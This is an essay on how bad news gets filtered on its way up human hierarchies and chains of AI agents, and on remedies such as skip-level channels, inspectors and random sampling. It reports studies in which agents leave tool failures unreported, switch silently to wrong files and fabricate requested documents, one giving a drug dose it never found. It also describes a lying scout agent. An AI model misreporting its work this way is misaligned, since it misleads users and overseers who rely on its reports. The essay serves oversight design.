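# Bypass channels, devil's advocates and raw-data access as remedies for filtered reporting

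## Why bad news is lost on its way up, in organizations and in chains of AI agents

Filtered reporting is the loss or softening of unwelcome information as reports move up an organization. For example, a mechanic finds that a third of a unit's trucks will not start. The workshop chief writes that the fleet "needs attention", and the battalion reports that readiness is adequate. A general then relies on that report to plan a move, though nobody would call anything in it a lie. Economists and management researchers have studied this pattern since at least the 1960s, mainly in government offices, armies and large firms.

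Bad news now gets lost between AI agents as well. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a file reader or a web search. Companies have begun to run these agents in chains, where some agents do the work and others rewrite their reports for a person to read. An agent that could not open a file may give an answer anyway, and the agent above it may pass that answer on without any warning that it is doubtful.

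People have tried several remedies, some of them far older than any theory of the problem. A skip-level channel lets someone report to a superior above their own without going through the layer between. Independent inspectors look for themselves. In software, a monitor agent does similar work from outside the chain, reading what the other agents did or wrote and reporting problems to a person. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the favored view, whatever they believe. A red team attacks or tests a plan or system to find how it fails. A dissent channel is a formal route for disagreement, with a duty to answer and protection for the sender. The person at the top can also skip the reports and look at the raw data. Which of these helps depends largely on why the news was lost.

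### Incentive and compression

Incentives and compression both cause news to be lost, and the two are easy to confuse. Subordinates gain by looking good or by telling superiors what they want to hear. Every layer also receives more than it can pass on, so it must shorten what it reports.

In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, explained bureaucratic behavior mainly through incentives. He assumed that civil servants want promotion and standing like anybody else, whereas the public-administration theory of the day, according to Econlib's guide to the book, held that they were motivated by duty. A government office has no profit figure to show who did good work, so supervisors fall back on flattery, seniority and popularity, and opinions inside the office drift toward the supervisor's own. In his account, this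 can happen without anyone lying, as long as agreeable reports benefit their writers slightly more than disagreeable ones.

Anthony Downs, an economist who consulted for the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the US military, worked on the same problem in the same years. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) summarizes his later book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). It defines a bureau in a way that makes subordinates dependent on their superiors. A bureau is a large organization whose members mostly live on their salary from it, whose superiors hire and promote based on an assessment of performance, and whose output is not priced by an outside market. Some officials are "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, and some are "conservers", who want security and convenience. Others have loyalties as well as interests, but they can still be biased. An "advocate"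 for naval warfare, for example, judges fairly within the navy but becomes highly partisan in any dispute with outsiders. Downs concluded that officials inevitably distort what they relay upward, so the people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and reflects their own preconceptions.

*Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (Stockfisch, 1976) applies the incentive argument to the military. Senior officials in the US Department of Defense get most of their technical and tactical advice from specialists below them, whose budgets depend on that advice. When a new weapon threatens to move money from one branch to another, forecasts of its worth are too high or too low depending on who writes them. Quantification did not prevent this, because analysts ran unvalidated combat models on unproven data and reached widely divergent conclusions that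 all looked equally objective. The department spent about $176 million on such studies and analyses in fiscal year 1974. Stockfisch argued from how the budget process works and did not measure how much information was lost or distorted. He noted that operations research in the Second World War had relied on hard evidence, much of which peacetime trials could also have supplied, and he suspected that the main difference was that people had reason to want such evidence in wartime.

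Reports get shortened on the way up even when nobody has a motive to hide anything. In Downs's model, handling information takes time and effort, and a decision-maker can weigh only so many issues and absorb only so much about each. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) draws two propositions from Downs's 1967 book that follow from these limits. The longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. And when many officials each condense a message before passing it on, the final version differs greatly in quality from the original. If six subordinates send a manager ten pages each and the manager may send only ten pages up, the manager has to cut five-sixths of the text. Qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence usually still reads well without them.

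Defenders of hierarchy would reply that the layers exist to condense information. Mises Wire describes the ideal, in which each rank passes on only what matters, until a president reads a two-page memo distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents. Tullock objected that this picture ignores whether each official has an incentive to pass on the best summary. The need to condense and officials' incentives therefore reinforce each other. Because something must be cut, an official who cuts the embarrassing paragraph can always say, often sincerely, that it was a detail.

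Giving the subordinate more space in the report is a rough way to tell whether compression or incentive kept the bad news out. If ten pages reveal bad news that one page left out, the trouble was compression. If the ten pages are just as cheerful, it was incentive. Most real cases will be a mixture, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since a promise of protection won't help a manager with sixty pages to read, nor will a longer template help a captain who is afraid of losing a promotion.

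### What five layers do to a piece of news

If each layer passes on a share *p* of the bad news it receives, the share that survives *n* layers is *p*ⁿ. With five layers that each pass on 80%, the surviving share falls from 80% after the first layer to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 33%. Two-thirds of the bad news is lost, although each layer drops only a fifth of what it receives. For 90% to survive five layers, each layer must pass on about 98%.

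Tullock called the effect "whispering down the lane", after the children's game. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. If each layer instead loses a constant 20% of what reaches it, the share that survives shrinks exponentially, while the share lost grows more slowly with each layer as it approaches 100%. The first layer loses 20 percentage points of the original message and the fifth loses 8. Removing any one of five layers raises the share that arrives from 33% to 41%.

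Downs adds that distortions often push in the same direction, so under many common conditions they accumulate rather than correct themselves. If a project is really 100 days late and five layers each misstate the delay by 10% at random, the errors partly cancel, and the figure at the top will typically be off by twenty-odd days either way. If all five layers instead shave off 10%, because a shorter delay always looks better, the figure at the top will be about 59 days every time. Averaging many such reports removes the random error but not the bias.

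The model is crude because it treats every layer as equally leaky and every item as equally likely to be lost. The one large data set on the subject suggests that neither is true. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to examine how well control passes from one level to the next. Control over output, where superiors go by results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Control over behavior, where superiors attend to how people work, showed almost no consistency between levels, apparently because it depends on local conditions. These findings concern control rather than bad news, so they apply only loosely here. Still, they give some reason to expect that a count of working trucks will reach the top more accurately than a description of the workshop's morale.

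The arithmetic also shows how much a second route can help. If two five-layer chains each deliver 33% of items and their losses are independent, together they deliver 55%. Under the same assumption, adding a direct line from bottom to top that carries 80% to one ordinary chain brings the total to 87%. Both totals fall toward the rate of the better single channel if the two routes tend to miss the same items, a problem known as correlated error.

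### Downs's countermeasures and what came of them

Downs thought it fruitless to look for a large organization without hierarchy, so he looked for ways to cope with hierarchy. In his 1964 paper, he granted that redundant channels and devices for bypassing the middle levels seem inefficient, but he defended them because without them the people at the top cannot check how much the official channel distorts information. *Inside Bureaucracy* contains a fuller list, and each of the modern remedies resembles something on it. The resemblance does not mean that the remedies came from Downs, since armies had inspectors long before anyone theorized about them.

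- A superior can use outside sources: the press, customers, another agency's figures. Independent inspectors belong here, and so do monitor agents, since both get their evidence without asking the people under inspection to summarize it.
- A superior can give subordinates overlapping responsibilities, so that each knows the other may report what he leaves out. A red team is a sharpened form of this, with a second group that owns the same question and has every reason to find the flaw.
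- A superior can discount for known bias, reading "nearly ready" as "not ready". Planted tests, in which someone hides a known fault and sees whether it gets reported, put a number on the discount. A devil's advocate supplies a bias in the opposite direction.
- A superior can bypass layers and talk to the people who saw the thing. Skip-level channels do this from below or above, and a dissent channel adds protection for the sender and a duty to answer.
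- An organization can use messages that cannot be distorted, in a form so fixed that no layer can reword them. Direct access to raw data and logs is the descendant.

Discounting is the easiest of these to apply and probably the weakest. A commander who knows that readiness figures run 20% high can divide by 1.2, but can't recover a fault that nobody wrote down. Discounting also penalizes honest subordinates, whose accurate figures are reduced along with everyone else's and who soon learn to inflate them. Distortion-proof messages have a different weakness. As Stockfisch's combat models illustrate, a number passed up unchanged is still distorted if an interested party chose the data and assumptions behind it.

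As a whole, these remedies are better at catching distortion than at removing the reason for it. Overlapping responsibilities raise the risk of exposure, but the rest leave the subordinate's incentives mostly unchanged. Stockfisch wanted to change those incentives by giving the military departments larger but fixed budgets and more freedom to divide them, so that a service would gain less by overselling a weapon to the center. Tullock considered four ways to handle supervision: limit the hierarchy to work that is easy to supervise, assign routine tasks, accept that subordinates will have some autonomy, or review their work at random and without warning. According to Econlib, he thought random review would discourage office politics and keep the cost of monitoring down. Surprise inspections and planted tests rely on the same reasoning.

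These remedies can also add bureaucracy. Downs argued that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to generate another, and gave the Bureau of the Budget and the General Accounting Office as examples. An inspectorate large enough to have its own layers is subject to the same filtering, with its own *p*ⁿ.

### The agent pipeline

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which some do the work and others turn their reports into what a person reads. In the most common design, an orchestrator agent divides the task among subagents, each subagent does its part and reports back, and the orchestrator writes the combined report. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this design hub and spoke in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for Australia's Gradient Institute. They warn that the orchestrator's weaknesses spread to the subagents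 and to every later stage, because the subagents generally cannot see the whole task.

A small example shows where news can be lost. An officer asks how many of the 150 trucks at three depots are ready to move, and an orchestrator assigns one depot to each of three subagents. Two of them open their maintenance files and report 41 of 50 and 44 of 50. The third gets an error when it tries to open its file, counts from last year's file in the same folder instead, and reports "46 of 50 ready, from the most recent readable records". This wording leaves out both the error and the age of the file. The orchestrator then adds up the counts and drops the remaining caveat, so the officer sees only the final report: "131 of 150 trucks are ready."

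The failure was still recorded in the third subagent's trace, which contains the error and the switch of files. Each agent has a trace, the full record of its messages, its tool calls and the results that came back. The storage system may also have logged a failed read. That log is telemetry, which means measurements that the surrounding system records automatically and the agent does not write.

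Reid and colleagues argue that chains of AI agents resist error less than human chains in one respect. A person might query an odd figure from a colleague, whereas an agent typically takes it as a premise and builds on it. In one of their invented cases, an agent that manages a power grid tells another agent that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet take a full load. The second agent, which writes public announcements, reads "stable" as "fixed" and tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge knocks out the substation. Neither agent gained anything from the error, so compression alone explains it. The report's examples are illustrations, and Reid and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that there was little data yet on how agent systems fail in actual use.

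### An experiment on unreported failure

Better evidence exists for the bottom link of the chain, where an agent reports on its own work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took their cue from management research on subordinates who hide bad results, and asked whether agents do it to their users. They define the behavior, which they call agentic upward deception, by comparing two documents. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the trace and *R* the final report, and let Φ be a function that scores success at the goal as 1 and failure as 0. Deception occurs when

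Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since Φ takes only two values, the inequality holds only when the report reads as a success and the trace shows a failure. An agent that lost track of an error counts the same as one that hid it, so "deception" here means a mismatch between report and trace, whatever the motive. The definition also misses partial exaggeration, such as a report that calls a shaky success a solid one.

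The researchers wrote 200 simple tasks across eight settings, including medicine and education, and arranged for each task to go wrong in an ordinary way. They removed any wording that pressed the agent to succeed or warned it against making things up. Eleven models attempted the tasks, and GPT-5, one of the eleven, also served as judge. For most tasks, the researchers measured how often the agent did not report the failure. When there was a similar file next to the unreadable one, they measured how often the agent answered from the wrong file without mentioning the switch.

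| What went wrong | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tools broken | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) | 62.5% |
| File opens but lacks the needed information | 55.0% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (Kimi-k2) | 76.4% |
| File unreadable, similar file beside it | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) | 53.6% |
| No tool for the requested download | 30.0% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) | 97.5% (Llama-3.1-405B, Deepseek-v3.1-terminus) | 72.0% |
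| Requested document does not exist | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (Deepseek-v3.1-terminus) | 60.7% |

The rates move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies forty tasks of each kind, so a five-point gap between two models represents only two tasks and means little. The overall level is more meaningful. On four of the five kinds of task, the average model left the failure unreported in most cases, and on the decoy files it switched without saying so in just over half the cases.

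When they could not download a document, some agents went beyond staying silent about the failure. They wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name, and in some cases analyzed it as if it were genuine. This happened in 22% of cases on average when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the document did not exist. The scoring was lenient, since it counted an agent as honest if the file or the answer gave any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote such files but labeled them, so its rate for nonexistent documents was zero. It still failed to report broken reading tools 62.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute its better results to work that OpenAI had done specifically against deception. If they are right, that training fixed the behavior in some situations but not in similar ones.

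The agents usually kept accurate logs. One agent looking for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto logged "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Anyone who read the log would have noticed the discrepancy.

Guo and colleagues then varied the instructions for three of the worst-performing models. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, cut the rate of unreported failure from 87.5% to 47.5% for Deepseek-v3.1-terminus, and by 22.5 and 35 points for the other two. This is a problem for pipeline designers, who impose fixed formats so that one agent's output will fit the next agent's input. If the format has no option for "could not open the file", the agent has no place to report that failure. Removing the follow-up task, so that the agent had only the download to report on, helped two of the models noticeably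 and the third hardly at all. Removing hints about the document's contents made no consistent difference.

They also tried telling the agent not to guess or simulate and to report anything abnormal. The rate fell from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5, from 63.8% to 25.0% for Deepseek-v3.1-terminus, and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2, which are larger reductions than the abstract's word "limited" suggests. Prompting is still a weak remedy for the person at the top, who can't tell the remaining silent failures from successes. Suppose three subagents each hit a failure, and each independently stays silent a quarter of the time. All three failures then reach the orchestrator in only 42% of runs, and more could be lost when it shortens the reports.

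All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for later ones. Even a single model could report one kind of failure reliably but not another. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always reported when a document did not exist, but when it had no download tool, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of cases.

### How far the comparison with people goes

AI agents have no careers to protect, so Tullock's and Downs's mechanism cannot apply to them as written, but something similar may happen during training. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers reward models more strongly for answers that look helpful, coherent and complete than for answers grounded in checkable facts. An agent with a broken tool then still produces what looks like an answer. They also offer a simpler explanation, that an error such as "file not found" reaches the agent as one line of text among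 many, with no penalty attached and no instruction about what to do next. They tested neither explanation directly, though the effect of fixed formats is consistent with agents favoring answers that look complete.

If agents filter bad news because of their training, remedies that work on a person's fears are much less effective on them. A promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up can change what a captain writes tomorrow, but it affects an agent only so far as its words also work as an instruction to report problems. Punishment is no more useful, and Reid and colleagues make the related point that agents are not accountable for their actions in the way that staff are. The remaining remedies are to change the training, the instructions or the form of the report, or to check from outside.

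Agents are easier to check from outside than people. The builder of a pipeline can keep a trace of every agent in it, while no army has a complete record of what its mechanics saw and did on a given morning. The definition of upward deception depends on having such a trace to compare with the report. Builders can also run the same agent on the same broken tool forty times and count how often it fails to report the fault, which gives a measured value for *p* that no one could get for a colonel. But the traces still have to be read. An officer with three subagents might look through all three traces, but with three hundred, somebody or something has to summarize them, which reintroduces compression.

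The other large difference, which counts against agents, is that they can be copies of the same model. Downs expected two officials with overlapping duties to check each other because they would have different ambitions and see different things. Two subagents built on one model may share every blind spot, and Reid and colleagues warn that their agreement can then pass for confirmation. Using different models helps only partly, because they often share training data and methods too. The results of Guo and colleagues offer some hope that models differ enough to help, since on the decoy files one model made the silent switch in 2.5% of cases and another in 90%. But these overall rates do not show whether two models with similar rates made the switch on the same tasks, which affects how well one can check the other.

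## Reports that skip the middle layer

When middle layers filter out news, the most direct remedy is to skip them. For example, a mechanic whose trucks won't start can write to the general, or the general can send someone to the workshop to look. *A Study of Upward Bypassing in the Process of Vertical Control* (Kuhlmey, 1983) defined bypassing as any tactic that short-circuits an organization's established channels of communication. Kuhlmey, a US Army captain, treated it as a departure from normal supervision and considered separately its effects on the sender, the receiver and the superior in between.

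Whoever sets up a bypass channel has to decide whether it is open to everyone or only to some ranks, and whether senders must give their names. The general may read the letters in person, or an aide may turn them into a weekly digest, which puts back a layer of filtering. If the general forwards a letter to the workshop chief for comment, the chief can often work out who wrote it. If the chief never hears about it, a mistaken report may go uncorrected, since the chief may be the only person who knows, for example, that the spare parts arrive on Thursday.

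Reports that skip the middle layer could deliver much more of the bad news. The five-layer chain described earlier delivers 33% of it. If the mechanic also uses a direct line half the time, independently of the chain, the line recovers half of what the chain loses, and about 66% arrives. Without the line, every layer would have to pass on 92% instead of 80% to get the same result.

Independence is a generous assumption. Arrival is only 50% if the mechanic's letters include everything the chain would have passed on, and 83% if they cover only what it would have dropped. Workers have some idea of what their boss will leave out, which helps, but those are also the most dangerous things to write about. Fear and disuse shrink the gain quickly. If the mechanic uses the line one time in twenty, arrival rises only to 36%. Overload on the general's side also shrinks the gain. If the mechanic writes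 half the time but the general takes in one letter in five, arrival is 40%.

### Open doors and hotlines

An open door or a hotline works only if the person with the bad news comes forward, and many people never do. India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidized food to hundreds of millions of people, and by one estimate 32% of the food does not reach the intended recipients. Yet the system registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) cite this figure in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* as a sign that people rarely use complaint lines, perhaps because they do not expect a complaint to help. The few who do complain are also unrepresentative, so a leader can't judge the size of a problem from the number of calls.

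Inside a company, the senior leader who receives a report that skips the middle layer can also be a reason employees hesitate to speak up. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing units and two research units that differed sharply on a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss. These leaders routinely dealt directly with staff several levels down as they gathered information, solved problems and allocated people and money.

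Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, reports that employees' reasons for silence depended on the leader's level. With immediate bosses, futility outweighed fear by about 1.8 to 1, because employees thought the boss couldn't do anything. With leaders further up, fear outweighed futility, and employees who thought speaking up was futile expected the leader not to care. Much of the fear came from habitual deference to authority, not from anything the leader had done. A general will therefore hear less than a workshop chief who is just as friendly.

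Formal channels may not help either. According to the summary, employees may feel less safe the more their leaders rely on hotlines, ombudspersons and scripted skip-level meetings, because having them implies that speaking up is risky. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" The interviews come from a single company, in units picked for contrast, and they record what people believed about speaking up, not how many reports a hotline gained or lost. Still, they suggest that a 50% rate of use is optimistic for anything that could embarrass a superior.

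It also matters whether the person who hears the news can act on it. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) covered 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units were more effective when their own employees or those of other units spoke up to the unit's leader, and less effective when employees took problems to coworkers with little power to fix them. The causation could partly run the other way, since a badly run unit gives its staff more to complain about. The study also did not cover reports to the boss's boss. Still, it suggests that a hotline to an office without authority does little good, and that going around the workshop chief has a drawback when the chief can order the parts.

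Even a trusted channel can bring in more reports than its recipient has time to read. If each of a general's 5,000 soldiers writes once a year and each letter takes ten minutes to read, the general needs about 21 full working weeks to read them all.

### The directed telescope

A leader who asks people directly does not have to wait for someone brave enough to write. The historian Martin van Creveld used the term "directed telescope" for the officers whom commanders send to look at chosen parts of their own army. *The Directed Telescope* (Griffin, 1985), a study for the US Army, traces the practice from Alexander the Great to the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Napoleon found that routine reports lacked detail and were often biased about morale and leadership, so he sent aides to check them. He ordered one aide to report on a corps's infantry, guns, stores and hospitals, and on the rumors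 circulating in it.

Griffin's clearest example of success is Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the British 21st Army Group in Europe at the end of the Second World War. As a young staff officer in the First World War, Montgomery had heard a British chief of staff ask, after the fighting at Passchendaele, why nobody had told him what conditions were like. Montgomery later kept six to eight liaison officers, mostly majors and all combat veterans, whom he chose himself. After a morning briefing, they drove to different parts of the front and asked commanders about patrols, ammunition, casualties and the next day's plan. They could go anywhere in the army group's area and reported to Montgomery in person every day.

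Montgomery checked what the liaison officers told him against intercepted German messages and the ordinary reports from headquarters. He also questioned them closely, and one officer described the questioning as grueling at times. Winston Churchill, who sat through nearly two hours of these reports, valued them as a cross-check on what headquarters and commanders had written. Griffin credits the system with giving Montgomery an unusually firm grip on the battle and found no evidence that anyone misused it. But many of the liaison officers died in action.

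Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French armies in the First World War, had less success with a similar system. He attached captains and majors to the operations sections of subordinate headquarters, where they inspected units, delivered instructions and checked that commanders had followed their orders. They reported directly to him. Many commanders lost their posts because of adverse reports, which Griffin blames on the excessive authority of some of these young officers. Griffin still thought the system helped people up and down the chain of command understand their orders.

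Griffin does not say how many of the dismissed commanders deserved it. Either way, a commander whose career depends on a captain's visit has a strong incentive to stage what the captain sees, and the captain then reports a tidy headquarters to the general.

Armies in the Second World War tried to limit this damage with rules. Officers of Phantom, a British radio unit whose patrols reported from the front straight to higher headquarters, had to send facts without their own conclusions and name the source of each. The US Third Army ran similar patrols, which some of its divisions regarded as spies. These patrols needed approval from the division's operations officer or another responsible member of staff before sending any message. This usually calmed the suspicion, but it also let the division filter reports about itself. Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, called such services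 highly valuable but warned that careless handling could damage relations between commanders.

Griffin drew his cases from whatever sources his college held, and they lean toward famous generals who won. He mentions commanders who lost battles because they took their observers' reports at face value, but he names none of them. His history shows that the method can work for a demanding commander with a few excellent officers, but not how often it does.

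### Phone calls to farmers in Telangana

A field experiment in the Indian state of Telangana gives a much better measure. In May 2018, the state government began handing out about $0.9 billion in paper checks to 5.7 million farmers, who needed the money for seed and labor before the monsoon. Distributing the checks was the job of 498 agricultural officers, most of them responsible for a single subdistrict with around 10,000 landholders in some 20 villages. Their superiors in the capital could not watch thousands of village meetings, and Muralidharan and colleagues note that lower officials often exaggerate their performance.

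The researchers designed a way to monitor the officers by phoning farmers directly, and the government carried it out. A lottery selected 122 of the 498 officers. The state's commissioner of agriculture told them by video conference that a call center would phone at least 100 of their farmers, and that both they and their supervisors would see the results. The department told the other 376 nothing. Callers completed 22,127 interviews across both groups of subdistricts, each lasting about four minutes. They asked farmers whether and when their check had arrived, whether they had cashed it and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers' ratings came from these calls, but the researchers measured the effect of the monitoring with bank records, which covered all the farmers, including the roughly 40% with no phone number on file.

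| | Officers not told of any calls | Effect of announcing the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who cashed the check before the monsoon | 69% | +2.4 percentage points |
| Farmers who ever cashed it | 83% | +1.3 percentage points |

The number of farmers who never got their money fell by 7.8%, so 17,771 more farmers were paid and about $1 million more was delivered. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that the call center cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered, which implies a total of roughly $36,000. The smallest landholders gained most, with the share who ever cashed a check rising by 2.2 percentage points. Reported bribery and satisfaction did not change, but there was little room for improvement because only 2% of farmers reported paying a bribe and 93% were satisfied.

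This result came almost entirely from officers working harder because they expected the calls, not from the information the calls produced. Supervisors received the ratings in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of the checks they would ever cash. The gap between the two groups of officers had opened in May and did not widen after the ratings came out. A skip-level route can therefore improve the work before anyone reads the information it carries, though presumably only while the people it bypasses believe that someone will read it.

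The design also avoided the weaknesses of a hotline. The call center chose farmers at random, so the results did not depend on who dared to complain, and it asked simple factual questions. The farmers' answers agreed with the bank records in 88.6% of cases. Muralidharan and colleagues considered that good enough to decide which officers to push, but not to justify serious personnel action after a single round, a standard Joffre should also have applied.

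Farmers, however, do not work for the agricultural officer. A mechanic who gets a call from the general's staff still has to work under the workshop chief, so honest answers could be less common inside an organization. The Telangana government also badly wanted the program to succeed, with elections coming.

### The argument for a strict chain of command

The main argument against skip-level reporting is about how the bypassed manager responds. *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (Friebel and Raith, 2000) models a firm in which a top manager hires a middle manager, who then hires a subordinate from the same pool of talent. The top manager sees the pair's joint output but not what each contributed. If the subordinate is good and the middle manager is not, the subordinate can try to prove this to the top manager and take over the middle manager's job.

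Let *φ* be the chance that this message gets through, from 0 under a strict chain of command to 1 with a fully open door. Let *s* be the chance that a weak manager's team does well with a strong subordinate, and *w* the chance that it does well with a weak one. A weak manager keeps the job only if the team does well and no damaging message arrives. With a strong subordinate, that happens with probability (1 − *φ*)*s*, and with a weak one, who has nothing to reveal, with probability *w*. The weak subordinate is the safer hire when

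*φ* > 1 − *w*/*s*.

Suppose that under a strict chain of command, a weak manager keeps the job 60% of the time with a strong subordinate (*s*) and 30% of the time with a weak one (*w*). The manager then does better by hiring a strong subordinate. The tipping point is 50%. With a fully open door, a strong subordinate always gets the manager replaced, while a weak one still leaves a 30% chance of keeping the job. The manager therefore hires a weak subordinate, and the top manager ends up with a worse team and nobody able to expose it.

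Friebel and Raith show that a fully open door can be the firm's best policy only if at least one of three conditions holds: the top manager has some control over hiring, future output matters more than present output, or openness has benefits besides exposing bad managers. If none holds, a strict chain of command earns more than a fully open door, although a partly open one may do better than both. Taking hiring away from the middle manager only partly solves the problem, because the manager can still withhold information from a promising subordinate, neglect their training or take credit for their ideas. Severance pay for a manager who loses the job despite good results can remove the motive for this, unless the job is so well paid that the firm finds it too expensive.

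Those higher up can also have reasons to punish whoever brings them the report. Friebel and Raith retell the story of David Edwards, a manager at Citicorp who learned of illegal banking practices and whose boss was uninterested. He went to the board of directors, which acted against the practices and fired him for being disruptive. In a taller hierarchy, a top manager who rewards someone for going over a superior's head may fear being bypassed next.

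The model is theoretical and includes no data on actual hiring. The paper supports it with the observation that the bypassed superior is often the one who complains when a subordinate breaks the chain, which would be odd if the chain existed only to protect senior people from too much information. By contrast, *Being Bypassed* (Blacher, 2025) found surprisingly broad support for skip-level meetings among 25 first-level engineering managers at US technology organizations. The sample is small and the study relies on the managers' own accounts, and a manager who felt threatened would be unlikely to tell an interviewer about hiring weak engineers. But the finding suggests that the threat is weaker in some workplaces than in the model.

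The argument also applies less to news about broken trucks than to news about bad managers. News about the trucks is one of the benefits "besides exposing bad managers" that can make openness worthwhile. But a third of the fleet standing idle is also evidence about the workshop chief's performance. If leaders use the route to collect facts about the equipment and not to decide promotions, they keep most of the benefit and the chief has less to fear.

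### Subagents that report past the orchestrator

Few of Friebel and Raith's premises carry over to a chain of AI agents. An orchestrator has no salary to lose, and a subagent gains nothing by replacing it. The person who builds the pipeline usually chooses the models and can see from traces who contributed what, which the top manager in their model cannot. One premise partly holds, because an orchestrator often decides which subagents to start and what to tell them, and so has a middle manager's power over subordinates. If developers trained orchestrators on how pleased users were with the final report, and direct messages from subagents made users less pleased, training could favor orchestrators whose instructions make such messages less likely. This is speculation, but it is a reason to keep the direct route out of the orchestrator's control.

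To bypass the orchestrator, the builder can either give each subagent a tool for writing to the person or have the system automatically deliver every subagent's report alongside the orchestrator's summary. Automatic delivery is safer because it does not require the subagent to notice that something is worth reporting. The agents tested by Guo and colleagues often left a failure out of a report they were already writing, so there is little reason to expect them to start a separate message about it. Some designs send such messages to a project manager agent instead of a person, which gives the person less to read but puts a layer back between them and the subagents.

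In the truck example, automatic delivery would put the third subagent's report beside the orchestrator's total. An attentive officer might notice the words "most recent readable records" and ask what was wrong with the current ones, but would still not see the error message. Unlike a mechanic's letter, which skips all five layers, a subagent's report comes from the first layer, so delivering it directly cannot restore what the subagent left out. When file-reading tools were broken, the average model in tests by Guo and colleagues reported the failure 37.5% of the time. If an orchestrator passed on 80% of those warnings, the person would learn of 30% of the failures. Direct delivery would raise that only to 37.5%.

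When there are three hundred subagents, the person can use the Telangana method and read a random sample of their reports. If one report in ten contains a warning that the summary dropped, a random sample of ten will include at least one such report about 65% of the time. The agricultural officers worked harder after the video conference, but it is an open question whether an orchestrator would summarize more faithfully after being told about the sample. This would be easy to test.

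A second report helps only a reader who compares it with the first. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of this with Anthropic's own Claude models. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts. Their reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The listener could catch the liar because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told it that any scout might be unreliable.

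Anthropic scored each listener against two simple rules, one that averaged all the reports, contradictions included, and one that ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. As the lying became more frequent, the listener built on Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the routes, while those built on the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. All the listeners had the same four sources, so the difference came from how they used them. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic concluded that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that the models were not disposed to act on this without prompting. It did not report a version in which the listener received a warning, so it is unknown how much a line in the instructions would help.

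Catching a liar was easier with the scouts than it would be in most pipelines, because their reports overlapped by design. The reports from the three depots do not overlap, so if the count for the third comes from last year's file, the officer cannot detect this from the other two reports, however carefully the officer reads them. The builder would have to add some overlap, for example by having a second subagent recount one depot chosen at random. That adds about a third to the counting work and checks any given depot one time in three. The second subagent should also run on a different model, or it may use the same old file.

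A related test by Anthropic supports giving the separate reports to one reader rather than letting the agents agree on a summary. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, but each agent had private facts that together pointed to the right one. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In the groups, agents either didn't share their private facts or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

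These two tests place conflicting demands on a pipeline's designer. A reader who discounts any report that disagrees with the rest will catch the lying scout, but will also dismiss the one subagent that honestly reports a broken file when the others report no problems.

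## Independent inspectors and monitor agents

A report that skips the middle layer still comes from someone inside the chain and contains only what that person or agent included. An inspector can instead check the trucks directly, for example by trying to start every tenth one in the workshop and recording how many do. Whether the general can rely on that number depends on what the inspector stands to lose by reporting it.

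### What makes an inspector independent

If the workshop chief picks the inspector, pays the fee, chooses the day of the visit and reads the draft first, the chief can influence the report without offering a bribe. An inspector who writes that a third of the fleet won't start can expect no more work from this workshop, and the next inspector will know why. For an inspector to be independent, someone other than the chief must appoint and pay them, assign the visits and decide on any dismissal. The inspector also needs access to every truck and record, and must report to someone the chief cannot overrule.

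An inspector is only ever independent of particular people. Inspectors general in US Army units work for the unit's commander, so they are useful to a commander who wants the truth about a workshop but of little use to a superior who wants the truth about the commander.

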